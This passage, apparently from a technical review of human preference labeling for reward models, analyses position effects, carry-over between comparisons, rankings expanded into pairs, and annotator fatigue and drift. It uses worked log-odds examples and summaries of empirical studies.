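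Suppose A truly leads B by 0.5 in log-odds, and the position effect adds 0.4 to the log-odds of choosing the left answer. With A on the left, the log-odds are 0.9 and annotators choose the left answer 71.1% of the time. With B on the left, the log-odds are −0.1 and they choose the left answer 47.5% of the time. Half the difference between the two log-odds gives A's true lead, 0.5, and half their sum gives the position effect, 0.4. Always showing A on the left would make its lead appear to be 0.9, and always showing B there would make it appear to be 0.1.

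Estimating both quantities for a single pair takes many labels. With 100 independent labels in each order, the 95% margin of error in this example is about 0.29 for either quantity, and with 1,000 it is about 0.09. Researchers therefore usually fit one position term to many pairs together. Standard software can do this. For example, *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) documents a package with an option to include an order effect.

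#### When one person sees both orders

If the same annotator judges a pair in both orders, the useful cases are those in which the annotator picks the same side twice. When the two judgments are independent, the model gives

$$\frac{P(\text{left twice})}{P(\text{right twice})} = e^{\eta_1 + \eta_2} = e^{2p}$$

In the example, the annotator picks left twice 33.8% of the time and right twice 15.2% of the time. The ratio is 2.23, and half its natural logarithm is 0.4. This ratio doesn't depend on the true lead, so researchers can add up these counts over easy and difficult pairs, provided that $p$ is the same for all of them.

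Many studies instead report consistency, the share of pairs for which the annotator chooses the same answer after the swap. This is a poor measure of a modest position effect. In the example, the effect lowers expected consistency only from 53.0% to 51.1%, because nearly all the inconsistency comes from ordinary randomness on a close pair. The share of left choices is a better measure. If each order appears equally often, the position effect raises it from 50% to 59.3%.

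### What random sides leave behind

Most collection protocols deal with position by assigning the sides at random. This prevents either answer from benefiting systematically, but it does not recover the true lead if the analyst then ignores the side. Half the labels for A come from the favorable position and half from the unfavorable one, so the pooled rate is

$$\frac{\sigma(d + p) + \sigma(d - p)}{2}$$

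In the example, this is the average of 71.1% and 52.5%, or about 61.8%. Converting that figure back to log-odds gives 0.48, slightly below the true lead of 0.5. The table shows how quickly this loss grows with the position effect for the same true lead.

| Position effect | A chosen when shown first | A chosen when shown second | Pooled rate with random sides | Implied lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
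| 0 | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 71.1% | 52.5% | 61.8% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 81.8% | 37.8% | 59.8% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 92.4% | 18.2% | 55.3% | 0.21 |

With a position effect of 2, random sides leave only about 0.21 of the original 0.5. As with random shifts in mood, the flattening of the logistic curve causes the loss. For small leads, the implied lead is approximately

$$4\,\sigma(p)\,\bigl(1 - \sigma(p)\bigr)\,d$$

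Randomizing the sides keeps the error from consistently favoring one response, but the measured difference still shrinks. It is multiplied by 0.96 when $p$ is 0.4 and by 0.42 when $p$ is 2.

If every pair has the same position effect, annotators still prefer the better answer more often overall, and the main drawback is that researchers need more data. To detect A's advantage as confidently as they could with no position effect, they would need about 8% more labels when the effect is 0.4, and more than five times as many when it is 2.

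Position effects cause more trouble when they differ between pairs. Suppose one pair has a true lead of 0.5 and a position effect of 2, perhaps because the answers are very long, and another has a true lead of 0.3 and no position effect. After randomization, the implied leads are 0.21 and 0.30, so the pair with the larger true lead appears to have the smaller one. In sport, a single home advantage often fits the data, sometimes only because there is too little data to show otherwise. Some statistical models relax the assumption of a single effect, including those in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025), where the order effect varies with the competitors' strength.

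An analyst who knows which answer was on the left can avoid much of the shrinkage by estimating $p$. In the leaderboard regression described earlier, this only requires adding the missing constant term. But one constant is not enough when annotators favor opposite sides. If half have a position effect of 2 and half have −2, the estimated constant is zero and the implied lead stays at 0.21. Correcting this requires a separate term for each annotator, so the data must record who made each choice.

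### Measurements on people

The simplest evidence is how often annotators choose each side. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, they favored the second response by 5.1 percentage points. The paper suggests that annotators may have a recency bias, or that stronger models may have produced more of the second responses. It describes the difference as small compared with the position biases of 25% to 75% that earlier work found in language models used to compare answers in place of people.

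Position can affect close pairs more than a small overall lean suggests. Suppose the whole 5.1-point gap comes from position and there are no ties. If all the pairs were evenly matched, the position effect would be about 0.10. If one answer led by two units in every pair, the effect would have to be about 0.24 to produce the same gap, because position can rarely overturn such a large lead. An effect of 0.24 would give the second answer 56% of the choices on an evenly matched pair.

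Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, report much larger leans. Fifteen experts compared Chinese paintings side by side and marked each comparison as a win for A, a win for B or a tie. Each expert's share of wins for A fell between 52.8% and 70.0%. If these figures came entirely from position and all the pairs were evenly matched, they would imply effects from about 0.11 to 0.85.

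However, the annotation protocol does not mention randomizing the sides. The five experts in each category all judged the same 612 pairs, so if the better painting was usually A, all five would lean toward A even without a position effect. The researchers had sorted the paintings into good, medium and poor groups, and a program that listed pairs in that order could have put the better painting first. Random assignment is unlikely to explain the lean, because it would normally put the better painting on the A side in 46% to 54% of the 612 pairs. The experts also declared ties at different rates, from 0% to 25.7%, which affects their share of A wins.

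Each expert saw 30 pairs again later in the session and gave the same answer for 78.3% to 93.3% of them. This consistency does not rule out a bias toward A if the repeats kept the original arrangement. Even a large position effect on paintings might not apply to written answers, since a viewer can take in two pictures almost at once.

*PerSo* (2026), a study of persuasion, shows how easily an effect of content can be mistaken for a position effect. Its human annotators also chose between two options, but the correct one came second in most of the cases they saw. The paper therefore warns that their choices partly reflect which option was correct.

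#### Tests with reversed pairs

Reversing the order deals with this problem because each answer then appears in both positions. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a comparison of human and model judgments in several languages, repeated a random 10% of its pairs with the options swapped. People's choices were more than 90% consistent on average, and people didn't particularly favor either option. This is the best evidence here that position has little effect on people, at least when they compare answers like these.

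Such high consistency also suggests that many of the choices were easy. If all the pairs were alike, 90% consistency without a position effect would imply the 95% win rate calculated earlier for retests, a lead of 2.9 units. Adding a position effect of 0.4 would only lower consistency to 89.3% and raise the share of left choices to 52.0%, so the test could miss an effect that matters on close pairs. Annotators who saw no difference could also declare a tie instead of picking a side.

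*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) tested people with 15 pairs of model outputs for each of 25 instructions, plus the same 15 pairs reversed, and divided each annotator's number of biased pairs by 15. If a pair counts as biased when the annotator picks the first answer in both orders, someone with no position effect will do so by chance for a quarter of evenly matched pairs, so the baseline for this kind of score should not be zero. Comparing how often annotators pick the first answer in both orders with how often they pick the second in both removes this chance effect. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports both rates for model judges (15.0% for the first answer and 4.2% for the second).

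*FiRE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures position effects in model judges comparing translations. The researchers decided not to test people because they worried that human annotators might remember the sentences or their earlier choices when shown the same pairs with the positions reversed. They describe this as a dilemma for other researchers to solve.

Memory would raise consistency, but it need not bias every estimate of the position effect. An annotator who remembers choosing A and chooses it again after the responses swap sides has picked once on the left and once on the right, so the pair counts as neither "left twice" nor "right twice". Recall therefore leaves fewer useful pairs but doesn't change the expected ratio between the two counts, as long as people remember left and right choices equally well.

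Researchers can also measure position effects without showing anyone the same pair twice. Three annotators judged each pair in the translation study, so the researchers could have randomized the order separately for each annotator and estimated the average position effect across many pairs. They can also measure an individual's lean toward one side from new pairs if the sides are random. After 200 comparisons without ties, the margin of error on a person's share of left choices is about seven percentage points, and after 1,000 it is about three.

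None of these human studies reports a position effect in log-odds for close pairs of written answers, which is needed to correct preference labels. They also do not separate the effect of being on the left from the effect of being read first. A researcher could do that by revealing the right-hand answer first on half the trials. Gooding and colleagues observed that work on training models from human feedback on summaries had said little about interface design, so readers often cannot tell how the answers were displayed. Datasets that store only a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer also omit which side each answer was on, and later analysis cannot recover it.

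## Carry-over from one comparison to the next

Randomizing the sides of a pair does nothing about what the annotator read before it. The resulting carry-over, the term $c$ in the general equation, can reach a label by several routes:

- The annotator repeats the last response, or avoids repeating it. Someone who has just picked the left answer three times may feel that the right one is due.
- The quality of the last item affects the next judgment. Assimilation pulls the judgment toward the previous item, and contrast pushes it away.
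- The first items in a session set a standard for what counts as good.
- The annotator sees the same prompt or answer again and remembers an earlier opinion of it.

Nearly all measurements of carry-over come from ratings, labels and yes-or-no decisions. They don't transfer directly to pairwise preferences, because an influence that lowers an annotator's opinion of both answers equally, as a bad mood does, doesn't change which one they prefer.

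### Repeating or alternating the last response

*Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) examined consecutive decisions by US asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. All three groups were less likely to decide one way if they had just decided that way, regardless of the merits of the case. According to Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #46*, judges were up to 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a grant than after a denial, across 150,357 cases. Umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike after calling one, across 1.5 million pitches.

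The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a short random sequence should look more balanced than it usually does. A 2014 draft of the paper models it with an imaginary urn. Suppose a judge believes that half of all cases deserve a yes and pictures them as ten balls, five of them marked "yes". After one yes, four of the nine remaining balls are marked "yes", so the judge sees a 44% chance that the next case deserves a yes. After two in a row, the chance falls to 38%. The judge then combines this expectation with the evidence, so the expectation matters most when the evidence is weak. The umpires fit this pattern, since the effect on their calls doubled for pitches near the edge of the strike zone.

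An annotator could have the same expectation about the two sides of the screen, which would affect close pairs most. Contrast could also explain the alternation, because a strong case makes the next one look weaker. To separate the two explanations, the 2014 draft held the previous decision constant and tested whether the previous case's quality still mattered. Among judges and loan officers, a very strong previous case did not make a rejection more likely. The 2016 version is more cautious and does not rule out contrast.

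Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, applied a similar method to language data. They predicted each worker's label $Y_t$ from the same worker's previous label and a reference label for the current item, which came from experts in most of the datasets:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{t-1} + \beta_2\,\text{Reference}_t + \text{noise}$$

If workers judge each item on its own, $\beta_1$ is zero. A positive value means labels resemble the ones before them, and a negative value means they tend to alternate. For yes-or-no labels, the researchers used the logistic version and also controlled for how often the worker said "true" on other items. The table shows $\beta_1$ for the workers who did each task well.

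| Task | What the worker recorded | Items per batch | $\beta_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual entailment | Whether one sentence follows from another | 20 | −0.169 |
| Event ordering | Which of two events happened first | 10 | −0.567 |
| Emotion in headlines | Scores, mostly from 0 to 100 | 10 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Translation adequacy | A score on a 100-point scale | 100 | +0.030 |

The first two coefficients are in log-odds, and the others are the change in a score per unit of the previous score. Event ordering is the closest of these tasks to preference labeling because the worker chooses between two options, although one of them is correct. If a worker would otherwise be equally likely to give either answer, a coefficient of −0.567 means they give a particular answer 43% of the time after giving it on the previous item and 57% of the time after giving the other answer.

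These negative coefficients come from workers who met an accuracy standard. Across all workers, the entailment coefficient was −0.102 and not significant. The overall coefficient for event ordering is small and negative according to the paper's text, but +0.198 in its table. When the researchers removed only the workers who gave every item in a batch the same label, the coefficients were −0.192 for entailment and −0.511 for event ordering. Mathur and colleagues could not tell whether the alternation came from contrast or from the gambler's fallacy.

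### Assimilation and contrast

The translation scores moved in the opposite direction. When the previous score was one standard deviation higher, the current score tended to be 0.03 standard deviations higher, which suggests slight assimilation. This coefficient was 0.192 among workers who had failed the quality checks. Among those who had passed, it fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last, perhaps because they had settled on a scale.

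Mathur and colleagues also compared translations that followed a low-scoring item with translations that followed a high-scoring one. The gap was 0.18 standard deviations when one worker scored each translation. Averaging 15 workers' scores only reduced it to 0.12, because all the workers saw a batch in the same order. A coefficient of 0.03 alone would produce a gap of only about 0.07.

These figures might disagree for two reasons. The comparison of gaps did not control for the translations' own quality, so some of the 0.18 could come from better translations following good ones by chance. The regression's 0.03 may be too low, because its reference score was an average over workers who had all seen the same order. That average already included any carry-over the workers shared, so the regression could detect only what differed between them.

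Shen, Lapedriza and Picard (2019), in *Unintentional affective priming during labeling may bias labels*, found signs of assimilation when people rated the emotion in computer-generated faces. In one experiment, neutral faces followed runs of two to four positive or negative faces. Between 50% and 58% of the neutral faces had a higher average rating after positive runs, and 31% to 43% had a higher one after negative runs. With about ten ratings in each condition, no single face showed a significant difference.

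Ratings also correlated with the annotator's own previous rating, at 0.06 to 0.13. This is weaker evidence of carry-over, because an annotator who rates all faces generously would also produce a positive correlation. In randomly shuffled sets, the correlation with the run of preceding faces ranged from −0.19 to 0.33 depending on the shuffle. The direction of carry-over seems to depend on the task and the items. One annotator interviewed for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) described a contrast effect. After several subjective texts in a row, the annotator felt they had started looking for signs of objectivity and rated the next texts as more objective.

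In a pairwise comparison, assimilation and contrast affect the label only if they shift judgments of the two answers differently. This could happen if the annotator reads the left answer first and compares it with the previous pair, then compares the right answer mainly with the left one. An excellent previous pair would then make the left answer look worse. An earlier pair can also draw attention to a particular feature. After catching an invented citation, an annotator may check every citation in the next pair and so give accuracy more weight, just as loneliness might lead them to give warmth more weight.

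The closest direct evidence comes from *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025). Participants compared 15 pairs of driving videos, and some first watched videos meant to make the self-driving car seem safe or unsafe. These opening videos significantly changed which clips people preferred. Earlier material can therefore alter pairwise choices, but an ordinary preceding comparison, which isn't chosen to change beliefs, might have much less influence.

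### A standard set by the first items

An annotator who has seen only one answer has little basis for calling it good or bad. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, built a statistical model of this problem and tested it on workers who judged the sizes of circles. The workers saw the circles one at a time, judged which tenth of the whole set each belonged in, from smallest to largest, and could not change earlier answers.

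In one experiment, two groups of 25 workers finished by rating the same five large circles. The group that had started with small circles gave them an average of 8.99 out of 10. The other group, which had started with the same large circles, gave them an average of 7.94 the first time and 6.78 the second.

The model assumes that a score depends on the item's position in the sequence and its rank among the items so far, plus random noise that is independent from one item to the next. In its simplest version, the item at position $t$ with relative rank $r_t$ (1 is the worst so far) receives the score

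$$y_t = \frac{r_t}{t+1} + \text{noise}$$

The first item always gets a score of about one half, whatever its quality. Wang and Pananjady prove that, if every order is equally likely, this score has the smallest average squared error of any available guess at the item's final standing. A conscientious judge with no prior knowledge would therefore show the bias too.

The table follows five circles through the model without noise.

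| Position | True rank, from smallest | Rank so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 of 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 of 3 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 of 4 | 4/5 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 of 5 | 1/3 |

The last circle is larger than the first but gets a lower score because it follows three bigger ones. Of the 50 workers who saw this sequence, 25 correctly remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had given the last circle a lower score.

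The method corrects each score by multiplying it by $t+1$ and rounding to the nearest possible rank. This gives the item's place among those seen so far, where the method inserts it. The last circle's score becomes $1/3 \times 6 = 2$, so it goes into second place and the final order is right. Without noise, the correction always recovers the true ranking, while raw scores can remain badly wrong however many items there are. With noise, the average error is proportional to the noise level when items are presented in random order. Wang and Pananjady prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

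The correction worked less reliably on real scores, because people already have some idea of how big a circle might be. Wang and Pananjady represent that knowledge as $n_0$ imaginary items seen beforehand, and divide by $n_0 + t + 1$ instead of $t+1$. A large $n_0$ leaves the scores almost unchanged. In the experiment with two groups, setting $n_0$ to 5 or 10 gave a better ranking than the raw scores, but setting it to 0 overcorrected. When they averaged over all 120 possible orders of five circles, the raw scores already did well and the correction made them worse. The model also leaves out anchoring on the previous item and any wish to stay consistent with earlier scores. They recommend using the corrected ranking to prompt further review, not to replace the scores.

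Annotators who see two answers side by side can compare them directly, without relying on a remembered scale, so a standard set early in the session should have little influence on which answer they choose. But it could easily affect how strongly they say they prefer it. "Much better" probably means that the gap is large compared with those seen so far, so annotators could label a moderate difference "much better" if the session opened with near-identical answers, but "slightly better" if it opened with obvious winners. The early standard could also affect whether they choose "both are bad". Nobody seems to have tested this on preference data, but it would matter to developers who keep only the strong preferences for training.

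### Many labels from one ranking

A ranking of $K$ answers expands into $K(K-1)/2$ preference labels, or 36 for InstructGPT's nine-answer rankings. These labels are not independent, because each answer appears in eight of them and the annotator's opinion of it affects all eight. An annotator who misreads the best answer and ranks it last reverses all eight of its labels.

Nine answers form 36 pairs, which can be labeled separately in $2^{36}$, or about 69 billion, ways, but the answers can be ranked in only $9! = 362{,}880$ ways. A ranking therefore holds at most about 18.5 bits of information. Once the annotator has placed A above B and B above C, the label for A and C adds no information because the ranking already puts A above C.

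For the score of a single answer, the loss is larger. Suppose all nine answers are equally good. If the eight labels for answer A were independent, its number of wins would have a variance of 2. In a ranking, its number of wins is the number of answers below it, which can be anything from 0 to 8 with equal probability and has a variance of 6.67. The eight labels are thus worth only $8 \times 2 / 6.67 = 2.4$ independent ones. For a ranking of $K$ equally good answers, the equivalent number is

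$$\frac{3(K-1)}{K+1}$$

which never reaches three, however many answers the annotator ranks.

This overlap need not bias the latent scores. If the annotator perceives each answer with one random error of the Gumbel form and ranks accordingly, every pair still follows the Bradley-Terry formula. The mistake is to calculate the uncertainty as though there were 36 separate judgments. Analysts can avoid it by treating the ranking as one observation. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, does this by treating the ranking as a series of choices, first the best of nine answers, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on:

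$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{q_k}}{e^{q_k} + e^{q_{k+1}} + \dots + e^{q_K}}$$

Here $q_k$ is the latent score of the answer in place $k$. The model still assumes that the annotator judges every answer by the same standard. If an error in the third answer makes the annotator look for similar errors in the next six but not in the first two, the reading order affects the ranking, and the formula has no term for this effect.

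Showing the 36 pairs one at a time wouldn't make them independent either, since the annotator would see each answer eight times and could remember earlier verdicts. Evidence on such repetition is scarce. *Analysis of Pleasantness Evoked by Various Airborne Ultrasound Tactile Stimuli* (2023) had participants rate the feel of ultrasound on their skin before and after comparing the sensations in pairs, and some of their ratings reversed. The paper suggests that the comparisons made people's judgments clearer, but feeling the same sensations repeatedly could also have changed them. The paper also says that pairwise comparison is less sensitive to earlier stimuli. That is plausible, because a shift that affects both stimuli in a pair equally cancels out, but comparing ratings from before and after does not test it.

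### Testing preference labels for carry-over

The lagged regression needs a few changes for pairwise data. Let $y_t$ be 1 if annotator $i$ chose the left answer in comparison $t$ and 0 otherwise. The log-odds of choosing left are then

$$\eta_t = d_t + p_i + \beta_1 y_{t-1} + \beta_2 \bar{q}_{t-1}$$

where $d_t$ is the left answer's lead, $p_i$ is the annotator's own position effect, and $\bar{q}_{t-1}$ is the average quality of the previous pair. A positive $\beta_1$ means that the annotator tends to repeat the last side and a negative one that they tend to switch. A negative $\beta_2$ means that a good pair makes the annotator less likely to choose the next answer on the left, as contrast would if it fell on the answer they read first.

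The analyst should estimate $d_t$ from people who saw the same pair after different items. If they all saw the same items beforehand, the carry-over they share enters the estimate, as may have happened in the translation data. The average quality $\bar{q}_{t-1}$ requires separate ratings because preference labels do not measure it.

Leaving out $p_i$ can make carry-over appear where none exists. Suppose half the annotators lean left by 0.4 in log-odds and the other half lean right by the same amount. All the pairs are evenly matched, and the previous comparison influences nobody. In the pooled data, the chance of a left choice is still 52% after a left choice and 48% after a right one, because an annotator who has just chosen left is more likely to be one who leans left. This four-point gap is enough to hide a tendency to alternate as strong as the asylum judges'. If everyone had the same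 lean, the regression's constant would absorb it and the gap would disappear.

Correcting for each annotator's lean with a separate constant causes an error in the other direction when people make few comparisons. If someone chose left in 10 of 20 comparisons and the order is random, theange of the next choice being left is 9 in 19 (47%) after a left choice and 10 in 19 (53%) after a right choice. The data therefore appear to show alternation even though there is none. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue describe both problems in their 2014 draft and control instead for a moving average of each person's decisions. Mathur and colleagues used the worker's labels on all items except the current one. Another option is to shuffle the order of each annotator's comparisons many times and repeat the regression. Shuffling removes any carry-over, so the resulting coefficients show how large an effect each person's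 lean and the small number of comparisons produce on their own.

An annotator whose lean changes slowly during a session will also give similar answers to neighboring pairs. Comparing answers further apart in the session helps to identify this, since the influence of one comparison should fade within a few items, while a slow change would still be visible ten items later.

No published study appears to have run this kind of analysis on a log of preference labels for language-model answers. Existing datasets are large enough, since about 7,200 consecutive comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 3.3 points on close pairs. But the analysis also requires the side on which each answer appeared, an annotator identifier and the exact order of the comparisons, and public datasets often omit at least one of these.

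### When carry-over averages out

If each annotator sees the pairs in a separate random order, the preceding comparison isn't systematically related to the current one. Carry-over then helps an answer about as often as it hurts it. Like random shifts in mood, it slightly shrinks the measured differences between answers. Mathur and colleagues recommend separate random orders for this reason.

If all annotators instead share a single random order, each item has the same neighbor for everyone, so adding annotators does not remove the error, as the gap of 0.12 with 15 workers suggests. A shared order can also make the data look more reliable. In the study of faces, Shen and colleagues found slightly higher agreement when everyone saw the images in one order than when they saw them in several, with a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.250 against 0.219. The difference in a related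 measure was not significant, but people who share the same carry-over should agree more.

Carry-over can also bias a model's win rate when related items appear in blocks, such as a long run with the model's answers on the same side. Suppose model A leads its rival by 0.5 in log-odds, and the annotator tends to alternate sides, so that choosing left lowers the log-odds of choosing left next time by 0.2 and choosing right raises them by 0.2. If sides are assigned at random, A wins 62.1% of the time, almost the same as the 62.2% without carry-over. If A's answers stay on the left for a long block, it wins only 61.1%, because each win makes the next one less likely. If the annotator instead tended to repeat the last side, with an effect of the same size, A would win 63.4% of the time in that block.

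In *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), 917 people judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. When people answered both questions about each tweet before moving on, they labeled about the same share offensive whichever question came first (58.5% and 58.8%). When they answered one question for the whole set of up to 50 tweets before starting the other, they labeled 59.0% offensive if that question came first and 54.4% if it came second. Carry-over from the first question could explain this difference, but so could fatigue or having already seen every tweet.

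Beck and colleagues (2024) reported that people's judgments of tweets changed with the order in which the tweets appeared. The people in that study labeled individual tweets for hate speech and offensive language rather than choosing between answers. An order effect can come from a tweet's neighbors or from how late it appears in the session, and few studies of annotation account for either. *Who and What?* (2026), an analysis of why people disagree about offensive language, lists item order among the influences it leaves out.

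Mathur and colleagues expected carry-over to have little effect on the ranking of translation systems in their data, because the systems appeared in random order and each system's score was averaged over many sentences. They were more worried about using scores for individual translations to train automatic metrics, since those scores remain biased. A similar problem arises with reward models because they are trained on individual comparisons, often with only one label for each pair.

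## Fatigue, practice and drift over time

Fatigue, practice and drift build up more slowly than carry-over, over an hour, a week or a whole project. Annotators get tired, they get better at the task, and their interpretation of the guidelines can shift. All three changes can make a person faster and alter their labels, so they are easy to confuse, but they affect a reward model differently.

### How each change enters the equation

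A tired annotator may stop reading some pairs and click on either answer, which raises the lapse rate $\lambda$. Suppose the better answer leads by 1 in log-odds, so that an attentive annotator chooses it 73.1% of the time. If the annotator answers 20% of comparisons at random, the rate becomes

$$0.8 \times 0.731 + 0.1 = 0.685$$

An analyst who fits the plain Bradley-Terry model converts this rate back to log-odds:

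$$\ln\frac{0.685}{0.315} \approx 0.78$$

The model therefore estimates the better answer's lead as 0.78 instead of 1. If the lapses occur only in the last third of each session, the pooled rate is 71.6% and the estimated lead is 0.92.

Tiredness can also lower the sensitivity $a$, when the annotator still reads every pair but notices less. Practice should raise $a$. Guideline drift mostly changes the extra weight $b$ on some feature, for example when an annotator gradually comes to treat "thorough" as "long". Tiredness could also increase the weight on length, because an annotator can see which answer is longer without reading either. The table compares these changes, again with invented sizes. In its last row, the better answer is the longer one in half of the pairs.

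| Change | Better answer chosen, lead of 1 | Better answer chosen, lead of 3 | Longer answer chosen, equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 95.3% | 50% |
| 20% lapses | 68.5% | 86.2% | 50% |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.78 | 68.6% | 91.2% | 50% |
| Sensitivity rises to 1.3 | 78.6% | 98.0% | 50% |
| Extra weight of 0.4 on length | 72.4% | 94.9% | 60% |

Lapses and low sensitivity look the same on pairs where one answer leads by 1, and only easier pairs distinguish them. An annotator who lapses and guesses at random on 20% of pairs will choose even a perfect answer at most 90% of the time, whereas an annotator with reduced sensitivity still gets the obvious cases right.

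The extra weight an annotator gives to length barely changes how often they pick the better answer. Checking accuracy on pairs where the better answer is known would probably not reveal this bias, but the reward model would still learn to favor long answers.

The figures for lapses assume that each careless click is equally likely to land on either answer. A tired annotator whose careless clicks all land on the left would choose the better answer 78.5% of the time when it is on the left and 58.5% when it is on the right. If the answers are placed at random, the average is still 68.5%.

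### Four studies of labeling over time

Researchers disagree about whether annotators' work gets worse over time. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, 2026) followed three students as they labeled tweets in Setswana. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (*A Glimpse Far into the Future*, 2016) analyzed about nine million image annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (*How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, 2018) used labels from 44 students for tweets about a US presidential debate. Malaviya and colleagues checked whether their question writers took more shortcuts as they went on. None of these studies used pairwise preferences.

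| Study | Task | Amount of work | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulmumin and colleagues | Sentiment of tweets | Seven batches of 500 tweets over ten weeks | Agreement between annotators (kappa) fell from 0.92 to 0.60 |
| Hata and colleagues | Yes-or-no checks of questions and answers about images | At least 100 tasks of 50 checks, about five hours | Agreement with the majority went from 88.1% to 89.0% |
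| Malaviya and colleagues | Writing reading-comprehension questions | About 17 questions each on average | Correlations between shortcuts and item number ranged from −0.09 to 0.02 |
| Räbiger and colleagues | Relevance and sentiment of tweets | First 50 tweets from each person | Annotation times fell over roughly the first 25 tweets |

#### Falling agreement in the Setswana tweets

Agreement fell most steeply between the fourth batch (0.82) and the fifth (0.64). Tiredness is one possible cause. Abdulmumin and colleagues also point to the university calendar, because the fifth batch coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, and the seventh with preparation for the end of the semester.

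The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labeled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labeled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for the 2,148 tweets with a gap of more than a day. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and interpretations of borderline cases.

That is plausible, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Many of the tweets labeled within a minute probably came from the early batches, since the average gap was under a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the seventh. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the gap from the effects of everything else that changed during the project. Students who labeled the same tweets within a minute of each other may also have been in the same room, where they could have discussed the tweets even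 though the software hid their labels from each other.

The students' runs of identical labels grew longer too, from an average of 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last two. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as "autopilot" labeling, which was clearest in two of the three students. However, the average run also depends on how often a person uses each label. If the labels come in random order and label $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of them, the average run is approximately

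$$\frac{1}{1 - \sum_k p_k^2}$$

In the final dataset, 15% of the tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. With those proportions, runs of identical labels would average 1.62 tweets even if students never repeated a label out of inattention. For a student who labeled 5% positive, 35% negative and 60% neutral, the average would be 1.94. The longer runs could therefore reflect a change in the tweets or in how the students distinguished negative from neutral.

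Most disagreements were over whether a statement was negative or neutral. The guidelines classed factual statements about bad events as neutral and explicit criticism as negative, and annotators could easily interpret this distinction differently over time. If disagreement grew mainly there, drift would be a natural explanation, while growth across all the labels would fit lapses better. The paper supports both explanations. Its maps of disagreement show confusion between negative and neutral intensifying in the later batches, but its discussion describes that confusion as stable and attributes the decline in agreement to a broad increase in disagreement across labels.

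#### Stable accuracy among crowdworkers

In the three Mechanical Turk tasks that Hata and colleagues studied, average accuracy changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points, while the time for a yes-or-no check fell from 4.5 to 3.4 seconds. We would expect this pattern if workers got faster with practice and did not tire. Individual workers' accuracy changed more, by about three percentage points in either direction.

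Annotators can also put in less effort without becoming less accurate. When workers described images, the share of distinct word pairs in their descriptions fell from 82.4% to 78.4%, and about 7% of workers ended up submitting generic but correct phrases that fitted almost any picture. A preference annotator could similarly start using a simple rule, such as choosing the longer answer, that is right often enough to pass quality checks.

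Dropout makes the results harder to generalize. Only 177 of the 3,913 people who did the yes-or-no checks completed the 100 tasks needed to enter the analysis. Hata and colleagues compared the same people at the start and end of their work, so the averages covered the same group. But these people had chosen to continue, and each person's record ends when they decided to stop, perhaps before their work got worse. The researchers also measured time as a percentage of each person's total work on the task, which could hide a decline during each sitting if people recovered between sittings.

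In an experiment with 1,134 workers, Hata and colleagues required an accuracy of either 70% or 96% on questions with known answers, and showed some workers their scores. Average accuracy was between 93.3% and 95.2% in all four conditions, and the rules had no significant effect on it. But of the 267 workers who could see that they needed 96%, 200 quit once they fell below it. A project with such a rule could show high and stable accuracy only because the less accurate annotators had left.

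#### Short sessions and early practice

The near-zero correlations in the question-writing study provide little evidence about fatigue, because Malaviya and colleagues asked people to write no more than 32 questions. The researchers also averaged the correlations across workers, so workers who took more shortcuts over time could offset those who took fewer. A worker who first improved and then tired could also show no correlation.

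Räbiger and colleagues discarded each student's labels after the fiftieth tweet to avoid the effects of fatigue, so their data can show only the effects of practice. They trained simple classifiers on each student's labels. Classifiers trained on easy tweets beat those trained on difficult ones in 13 of 54 comparisons for the first 25 tweets, and in 36 of 54 for the next 25. One explanation they offer is that early labels are so noisy that a tweet's difficulty makes little difference. But the comparisons reused the same tweets with different settings, so they provide much less evidence than 54 independent tests would.

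The studies conflict less than they appear to, because their tasks and working conditions differed. Checking an image for a few seconds is easier to sustain than judging indirect political commentary. The crowdworkers could leave whenever they liked and risked losing pay for rejected work, whereas the three students earned an hourly rate and had to finish fixed batches around their exams. Professional annotators who compare long answers may, like the students, face harder judgments and have less freedom to stop, so their judgments may be less stable than those of the Mechanical Turk workers.

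### Repeated choices between options

Transport researchers have studied fatigue with almost the same statistical model that developers use for preference labels. In their surveys, people choose repeatedly between trips that differ in features such as time and cost. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, analyzed five such surveys, each with eight to 16 choices per person, and estimated a separate sensitivity $a_t$ for each place $t$ in the sequence. For two options, the log-odds of choosing the left one are

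$$\eta_t = a_t\,(q_L - q_R), \qquad a_1 = 1$$

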